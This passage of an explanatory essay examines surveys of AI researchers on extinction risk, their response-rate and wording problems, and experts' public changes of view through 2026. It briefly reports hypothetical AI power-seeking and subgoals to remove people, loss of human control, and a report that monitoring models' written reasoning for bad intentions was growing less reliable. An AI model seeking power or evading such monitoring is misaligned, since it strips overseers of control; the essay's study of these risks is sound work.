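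| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2% | – | – | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 48% | 68% | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 38% | 70% | 2047 |

A dash means that Müller and Bostrom or Grace and colleagues do not give a comparable figure. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but its blog still listed none in January 2026. The newest figures in the table therefore describe opinion in October 2023.

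The most-cited researchers no longer stand out as they did in 2013. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was 48% among participants who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

### A closer date and an unchanged median

Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and many researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Yet researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys.

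The date itself is not very reliable, since Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is close to the same event, and the answer was 2116. That date had also moved earlier, from 2164, so the direction of the change is better supported than any particular year. It is less clear that researchers had become more impressed with AI in all areas. For the 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the expected dates moved only a year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

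One possible reason the median stayed still is that respondents estimate outcomes on the assumption that the machines will exist. Dr. Maren, the invented researcher who puts extinction at 5%, could decide that the machines will arrive 13 years sooner and still answer 5%, because she is only estimating what happens once they exist. A closer date should raise her answer only if she thinks those 13 years would have made people safer, for example by giving them time to solve alignment. MIRI and many other advocates of the risk argument think this. The steady median suggests that the typical researcher does not, or that other news from 2023 seemed reassuring. Grace and colleagues did not ask people why they answered as they did, so we can't tell which.

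The median is also a poor measure of change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 42% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, about 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. The median falls in the second group and would stay there unless quite a lot of people changed their answers. In 2022, 48% had given 10% or more. If another 3% of participants had done so, the median would have doubled to 10%, and commentators might have reported a collapse in concern the following year.

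The other columns of the table do show a fall in concern between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 usable answers in the first year and 2,704 in the second, that ten-percentage-point drop is more than four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly. Researchers seem to have moved towards the middle of the scale rather than become more confident that AI will turn out well.

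The wider pool of researchers surveyed in 2023 almost certainly doesn't explain the 13-year shift in expected dates for machines that outperform people at every task. Grace and colleagues found that those dates differed by only about three months between people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the four new venues. They say the two groups had similar opinions in general, but their published comparison covers only dates. The newcomers could therefore have been less worried, which might account for some of the fall in the mean.

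The surveys also don't follow the same people over time. The median may have been 5% in both 2016 and 2023 because nobody changed their mind, or because many people changed it in opposite directions. Many of the authors invited in 2023 had probably not yet published anything in 2016. The matching medians also don't show that opinion was steady between those years, since Zhang and colleagues found 2% in 2019 when they surveyed authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 round. Either concern fell and then recovered, or two surveys of similar people can differ by three percentage points for reasons unrelated to opinion.

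### Asking directly about extinction

"Extremely bad" is vague, so Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three direct questions. In the most general one, participants estimated the chance that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, and 47% of participants gave at least 10%. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version that mentioned people being unable to control advanced AI.

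In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace argues that the similar answers make the finding robust. Each person answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and the typical answer was at least 5% whichever wording people saw. This is good evidence that the 5% does not come from one odd phrase, but the answers don't fit together well as estimates. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, but it got the higher median.

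The averages differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), which adapted the general question for its own audience, gives that question's 2023 mean as 16.2%. The mean for "extremely bad" in the same 2023 survey was 9%. The question format may explain part of the gap. A person dividing 100% among five outcomes must take probability away from the good ones to give more to the bad, whereas a person filling in a single blank can write any number. A difference between means from the two kinds of question therefore doesn't by itself show that opinion has changed.

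### More support for research than for alarm

The largest lasting change in the table is in support for giving AI safety research higher priority. In 2016, 49% of researchers said society should prioritize it more than it did at the time. That figure rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT and the public letters.

The change may be larger than it looks. Respondents compared the priority they wanted for safety research with the priority it had at the time, and the field grew between 2016 and 2022. Someone who thought in 2016 that safety needed a few hundred researchers might have been satisfied by 2022, so a rising share means that the amount of safety research respondents wanted grew faster than the field. But Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI. Their examples included work on long-term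 existential risk, making algorithms easier to understand, and formally verifying software. A researcher could want much more work on understanding algorithms and verifying software while thinking that research on existential risk is a waste of money.

Many more surveyed researchers considered existential risk from AI worth researching in 2022 than in 2016, but the typical probability they gave to catastrophe hardly changed. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

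### Opinions on single premises

Some of the questions test individual steps of the risk argument, and researchers accept some steps much more readily than others.

Grace and colleagues asked participants about a version of Good's loop, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was that this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The typical researcher has long thought that human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence eventually, but not within two years. Grace and colleagues' participants gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance that it would be within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10% and 75% to a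 similar question a decade earlier, and the most-cited authors among them gave 5% and 50%.

Participants read a summary of Russell's argument that giving AI the right goals is difficult because an advanced AI will deliver "exactly what you ask for", which may not be what you want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. They rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

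The researchers surveyed were least convinced that AI would seek power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043 and asked how likely each was. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. This result bears on instrumental convergence, the fourth premise, which may be where many researchers stop accepting the argument. But a median below even odds is still consistent with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

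In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% of respondents agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 people took part, about 5% of the researchers Michael's team tried to reach.

That 36% is hard to reconcile with ESPAI's results. A nuclear war might leave billions of people alive, so agreeing with Michael's statement should be easier than expecting extinction, yet 58% of ESPAI participants in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The two groups of researchers may hold different views, but ESPAI participants were also assuming that machines better than people at everything would exist, while Michael's respondents were not. The word "plausible" is also ambiguous,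 since many people would not call a one-in-twenty chance plausible and others would.

### What researchers worry about most

A person can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity without that being their main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that only 3% prioritised existential risks. They asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and let respondents answer in their own words. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted thousands of replies by hand.

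The 3% doesn't fully support that answer, because the question asks each person only what worries them most. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but is certain that AI is already spreading lies may well write about lies. The 2023 ESPAI found the same order of concerns when it instead asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86% of participants, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. Both surveys are evidence that existential risk is not what most AI researchers think about first, but not that they consider it negligible.

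Most researchers are also optimistic on the whole. In the summer 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks and 9% said the reverse (reported in Tech Brew, 2025). In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who answered another question, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

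### Will scaling be enough?

The AAAI's 2009 panel had doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. In March 2025, the AAAI published a report by a new presidential panel on the future of AI research. This panel asked the AI community whether scaling up current approaches, mainly with more data and computing power, would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% said that this was unlikely or very unlikely.

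Researchers have misjudged this kind of question before. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people which approaches from a list might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Those last three together produced most of the progress of the following decade.

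Progress in 2026 has weakened the argument that very capable AI is far away because scaling has limits. Participants in the 2023 ESPAI expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. AI systems solved several such problems in 2026. By November of that year, Conitzer thought AI could already do so much that "not much speculation is needed".

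The 76% may still be right about scaling itself, because developers did more than make their systems bigger. They also introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, and a respondent could fairly say that this was the new idea she had thought was missing. Whether reasoning models count as one of the "current approaches" of early 2025 depends on how the term is defined, since the first were already in use by then. The answer matters less to the risk argument than it may seem, because the argument's first premise requires only that people can build AI much more capable than themselves, by whatever method. Someone who expects scaling to fail may still expect a later method to work.

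### Whether to slow down

In the ESPAI question closest to "calls for action now", Grace and colleagues asked participants in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the participants, 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose much slower), 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose faster. So slightly more researchers preferred speeding AI up to slowing it down in the year of the public letters, when most wanted more safety research and their median estimate of the chance of disaster was 5%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result can't be compared directly with the 35% because the ESPAI question had no option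 to stop.

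## How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

The 5% figure that newspapers quoted in January 2024 is based on answers from about one in seven of the researchers AI Impacts invited. Critics have objected to who answered, the wording of the questions, and the idea that AI researchers can estimate the probability of extinction at all. Some of these objections have good replies. The surveys are fairly strong evidence that concern reaches well beyond a small group of campaigners, but weak evidence of how large the risk is.

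### The people who did not answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 150 answer, and half of those, 75 people, give at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 850 who did not answer would have said the same, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. The replies alone cannot narrow this range, and a larger survey with the same response rate would leave it just as wide.

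Both ends of the range assume that the researchers who didn't reply all agree with each other, which is hard to believe. A more useful estimate depends on how much more likely concerned researchers were to reply than the others. If they were twice as likely, an even split among the replies would mean that a third of everyone invited was concerned. For the true share to be only 10%, they would have to be nine times as likely to reply, with 75% of them replying compared with about 8% of everyone else.

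Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that it did not select for people worried about AI risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so very few people can have left because of the extinction questions. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least concerned.

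Some recipients may have recognised the team and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including MIRI's, and each had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.

Her best evidence that enthusiasts for the risk argument did not produce the 5% median comes from participants who had hardly considered the subject. Among those who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which meant a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Only about 10% of all participants called the subject a particular interest.

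But everyone in that comparison still chose to answer. Some researchers who have never thought about superintelligence may reply because they enjoy guessing about the future, while others may delete the email because they think such guesses are worthless. Those sceptics would probably give low estimates of the risk, and excluding enthusiasts from the results does not correct for their absence. In 2024 AI Impacts offered non-respondents a link to explain themselves. Twelve people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace doubts that as many as 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If 10% did, and all of them would have answered below 5%, the concerned share would fall from 50% to about 46%. That estimate assumes that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, which nobody has shown.

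Some kinds of researcher were also less likely to reply, which may have skewed the results. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied slightly less often than average and gave higher chances of extinction, so their lower response rate pulls the result down. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior people. If she is right, the results somewhat overstate concern, since participants with 20 years or more in the field were less likely than others to give a 5% chance of extinction.

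These problems affect the median less than they affect the other figures. Participants who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the mean and the share answering 10% or more, even if the median stayed the same.

### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take the survey in 2023, but declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some require participants to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He liked some of the questions but thought the survey was about how much people should worry, and he wanted researchers to get funding to assess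 each risk carefully.

The assumption can distort how people read the results. Someone who sees a 40% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do, puts the overall chance of catastrophe from them at 2%. A newspaper that reports her answer as 5% more than doubles it. Many researchers do doubt that such machines will exist. When O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed.

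However, the assumption cannot fully explain the 5%, because the median was the same when AI Impacts asked about extinction directly, without the assumption. Dietterich could answer that the direct question came at the end, after participants had spent about 15 minutes imagining very capable machines.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Without one, two people who both write 5% may have quite different events in mind. Grace concedes that she does not know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for permanent disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. Some participants wrote in outcomes other than extinction. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore went further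 than the data.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the most serious threats to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that it pays participants to reduce bias.

A survey's wording can change its answers even when the team running it is neutral. Grace and colleagues asked participants when machines would outperform people at every task, using two versions of the question. Half the participants saw a probability and estimated how many years it would take to reach it. The other half saw a number of years and estimated the probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Participants were assigned to the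 versions at random, so the wording explains the difference. Wording probably affects estimates of extinction risk too.

### Why 3% does not contradict 5%

O'Donovan and colleagues agree with much of Dietterich's complaint. They say that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In their survey, 3,718 people wrote down what most worried them about AI, and 3.4% of them mentioned existential risk.

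The 3.4% from UCL is the share of respondents who named extinction as their greatest worry, while the 5% from AI Impacts is the median probability that respondents gave it. If a hundred researchers each put extinction at 5% but worried more about something else, the median would be 5% and the UCL share would be zero. Researchers could also give extinction only a 1% chance and still name it as their greatest worry, because everyone would die.

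The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the replies. The researchers could put each reply in up to three of 51 categories. "Alignment and control" received 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0%, unspecified "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Adding these to the 3% for existential risk gives 12%, more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. The 12% overstates concern about catastrophe, since some replies count twice and others are mild. One reply under "advanced AI" reads, "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Combining the misuse categories in the same way gives nearly 25%, so misuse still worries more of these researchers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in her article for Responsible AI UK that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story".

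Grace puts the response rate at 15% for her AI Impacts survey and 4% for the UCL survey, but O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL rate as 7.6%. They invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Their rate counts everyone who started, while Grace's counts only the responses analysed. On her count, the share of invited researchers who worry most about existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%, depending on how the people not counted would have answered. Response rates therefore give no reason to prefer the UCL survey to the AI Impacts survey.

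A higher response rate leaves less room for bias but does not guarantee less of it. AI Impacts also paid participants, which UCL did not, and compared them with people who had not replied. But the UCL team invited people from a wider field, including scientists who apply AI in other subjects and social scientists who study it. Its survey is better for learning what that wider group thinks about, while the AI Impacts survey is better for learning what probability authors at leading venues will give when asked.

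### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the AAAI, established scientists whom the society has honoured. His one question was when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts think AI is a threat to humanity.

Stuart Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years". That November, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. They said that his headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also asked whether we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts think those are more than 25 years away.

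Müller and Bostrom had asked about outcomes, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. This makes concern about catastrophe look greater than it was, because it includes outcomes far less severe. These respondents gave existential catastrophe alone an average chance of 8%. According to FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell found that the two surveys had similar results. Dafoe was an associate of the institute, so this was not a neutral verdict, but readers can check the main point by reading Etzioni's question.

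Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his article as contributing data and said he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details. His conclusion follows only if a danger more than 25 years away is not worth counting. Some of the fellows may have believed that, but Russell gave the same answer as they did without believing it. We therefore cannot tell from the poll how many fellows held each view.

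### What a stated 5% means

Few people have practice with small probabilities. A researcher who submits conference papers every year can learn to tell a 40% chance of acceptance from an 80% chance, but she gets no such practice in telling a 5% chance of a unique event from a 0.05% chance.

According to Grace's FAQ, Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the researchers changed how they asked. The respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

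Grace gives several reasons to doubt that her participants' 5% really stands for a tiny number. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many participants gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were also confused attempts at tiny numbers. People who had thought a lot about the subject had more opportunity to notice such a mistake, yet they gave similar or higher answers. Grace also knows of only one study that found people making this mistake.

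These are good arguments against a rounding error, but they are weaker against the possibility that many participants had no number in mind and wrote 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". It is also unclear whether the "1 in X" answers were more honest, since an example about lightning may pull people towards similarly tiny risks, just as a box marked "%" pulls them towards whole percentages. The 5% is good evidence that the typical participant did not regard the danger as absurd, but it is too unstable to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

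Even specialists can easily misread a survey percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and regularly asks its more than 300 experts about the future of AI. LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came.

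A panellist's forecast of how the panel will vote can differ from the probability she gives the event itself. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. Her best forecast of the vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another panellist might give the same forecast while certain that progress will be moderate, because he expects 26% of his colleagues to choose "rapid" anyway.

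Two readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Some panellists had probably misread the question too, and at least one said that he had, so correcting the report could not fix their answers. The error affected one question out of 18. The institute had a sensible reason for the odd wording: people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts.

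### Skill at forecasting

Even if everyone answered and understood the questions perfectly, the result would still be a forecast by people who, as Grace and colleagues put it, are experts in AI research and not in AI forecasting. Their recent forecasting record is poor, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. AI experts underestimated progress, though by less than the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

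Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

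These misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, so people who had expected a slowdown were wrong about many things at once. His ranking of the groups also does not hold for every question. In spring 2026 forecasts reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

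Researchers who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers, but Todd's scores do not show that they did. In its main question about outcomes, AI Impacts tells participants to assume that very capable machines exist, so being wrong about when they will arrive does not make an answer wrong. The outcome then depends on the machines' goals, whether developers can control them, and how governments and everyone else react. Skill at predicting test scores is weak evidence of skill at judging any of these. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. Anyone who had inferred rapid change in the world from rapid progress on tests would have done worse on those questions.

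The record does undermine one reason for a low estimate, the belief that such machines are too far away to matter. A researcher who gave a 1% chance of extinction within 100 years ought to reconsider if her main reason was that she expected AI to take most of that time to catch up with people.

Forecasts of extinction are also almost impossible to score. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them. If humanity survives the century, that outcome is only about 1.05 times as likely under a forecast of one in a million as under a forecast of 5%, so it is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Forecasters of extinction therefore get almost none of the feedback that weather forecasters use to improve when they find out each day whether it rained.

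*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a partial substitute, in which top forecasters earn points for predicting one another's judgments. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but it rewards agreement, so a group that shares a mistake can score well. The paper acknowledges that any gain in knowledge may extend only one to five years ahead.

Researchers can also ask experts about nearer events that bear on the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the LEAP panel predicted when a government would restrict the release of an AI system, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released. The outcomes of such questions will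 eventually show who forecasts government action well, which is relevant to forecasting catastrophe but very different from it.

Specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less ordinary ones. His first example is the conditional forecast, a prediction of what will follow if some other event happens first. The main AI Impacts question about outcomes requires a conditional forecast.

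## Which experts have publicly changed position since 2023, and why?

The public record can show when famous researchers change their minds, but the surveys of AI researchers can't because they don't follow the same people from one round to the next. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In spring 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI might end humanity. LeCun disagreed with them and still does.

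### Hinton and Bengio

Before 2023 Hinton thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and he assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Language models had become much more capable than he expected, despite having far fewer connections than a brain. He had also come to think that digital systems learn better than people do, because thousands of copies of a model can study different material and share everything they learn, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words. In May 2023 he left Google, where he had worked for about ten years, so he could talk freely about the risks.

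Both of Hinton's reasons concern how capable AI will become and how soon. He relies on instrumental convergence to argue that capable AI could be dangerous. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his warning that AI could cause harm without anyone intending it, because an AI pursuing whatever goal people give it could adopt subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people".

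Hinton's estimates of the probability have risen and fallen since 2023. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he first gave a figure of about 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later. MIRI quotes him putting the risk at "more than 50%" in April 2024. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, and in October he told the Guardian that the chance of extinction in the next few decades was 10% to 20%. Over time, he has come to expect the danger sooner. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), also from 凤凰网, quotes him saying that he once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. ESPAI also found that dates had moved closer, while probabilities stayed steady.

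Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's figure came from neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction. He wanted people to know that something extremely serious could really happen, and he pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Hinton thus conceded that no calculation produced the number, but he thinks the probability is too large to ignore. He has also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

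Bengio had known about the arguments for years. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that in 2019 he, Stuart Russell and LeCun debated whether AI could ever understand human values. But Bengio expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After using ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, he decided that it might take only a few years. He later wrote that the change had been emotionally hard, because researchers want to feel good about their work and he now had to consider that his might be harmful.

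By September 2026, Bengio was saying that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those for nuclear weapons (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). In November he told CBS News that society isn't ready for what is coming (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

Both men changed their minds because they came to expect the premises about goals and control to matter sooner, not because they encountered a new argument for the risk. Those premises were already at least fifteen years old. The two men's changes of mind are therefore good evidence that the AI systems of 2022 and 2023 surprised two people who understood neural networks as well as anyone. They are weaker evidence that the premises about goals are correct, because that question is less clearly a matter of expertise in neural networks.

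### Four collective statements

Hinton and Bengio both signed collective statements, but signing them meant agreeing to quite different things. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign the letter.

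In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed that statement too, but the three company heads did not.

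The newest statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), came from inside AI companies. It says there is "a real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

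| Statement | Central wording | Who signed | What a signatory has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | Over 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk | Action now, for any of several reasons |
| May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures | A probability of extinction too large to ignore |
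| October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Over 100,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio | Action now, in a very strong form |
| July 2026 | "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Action now, but only to make a slowdown possible |

The latest statement asks for less than the one before it and does not mention extinction, so the statements have not grown steadily stronger. The signatories have changed, though. In 2023, critics could say that the people calling for a slowdown were mostly outsiders, but that was no longer true by July 2026.

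It is harder to tell how common the view is inside the companies, because we don't know how many employees saw *Pacing the Frontier* and could have signed it. Survey researchers at least know how many people they asked, even if only 15% respond. If 5,000 employees could have signed, 23% did, but if 20,000 could have, fewer than 6% did. Some of those who didn't sign will have disagreed, while others will have been busy or worried about their careers.

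Signing also doesn't mean accepting any particular argument. In a comment beneath *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google raises the possibility that AI will be as important as electricity and asks for assurances about safety and the public interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Only Gao's comment comes close to the risk argument. Dr. Maren, who rejects the intelligence explosion, might have hesitated over even this mild request because it starts from the possibility of runaway acceleration.

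### September 2026

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company's internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement (Pachocki, 2026). He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its systems at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

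Pachocki did not give a probability of extinction, and his essay does not describe a reversal of his views. He recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results from OpenAI's reasoning models and wondered "how to alert people to the significance of this". Part of what he reports as new is a technical problem. OpenAI had relied on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but its tests showed that this was becoming less reliable.

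Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, and his post reached more than 100 million people within days. He claimed that the companies were acting irresponsibly and, separately, that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

Coxon's second claim is about his colleagues, and several of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. (Some news reports credited this figure to Coxon.) Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes these posts and a more cautious one from Jason Wolfe of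 OpenAI, who saw several ways for AI to go badly but did not know what probability to give literal extinction. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". He was speaking in a video for Palisade Research, a safety non-profit that collected testimonials from current and former laboratory staff (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, 2026).

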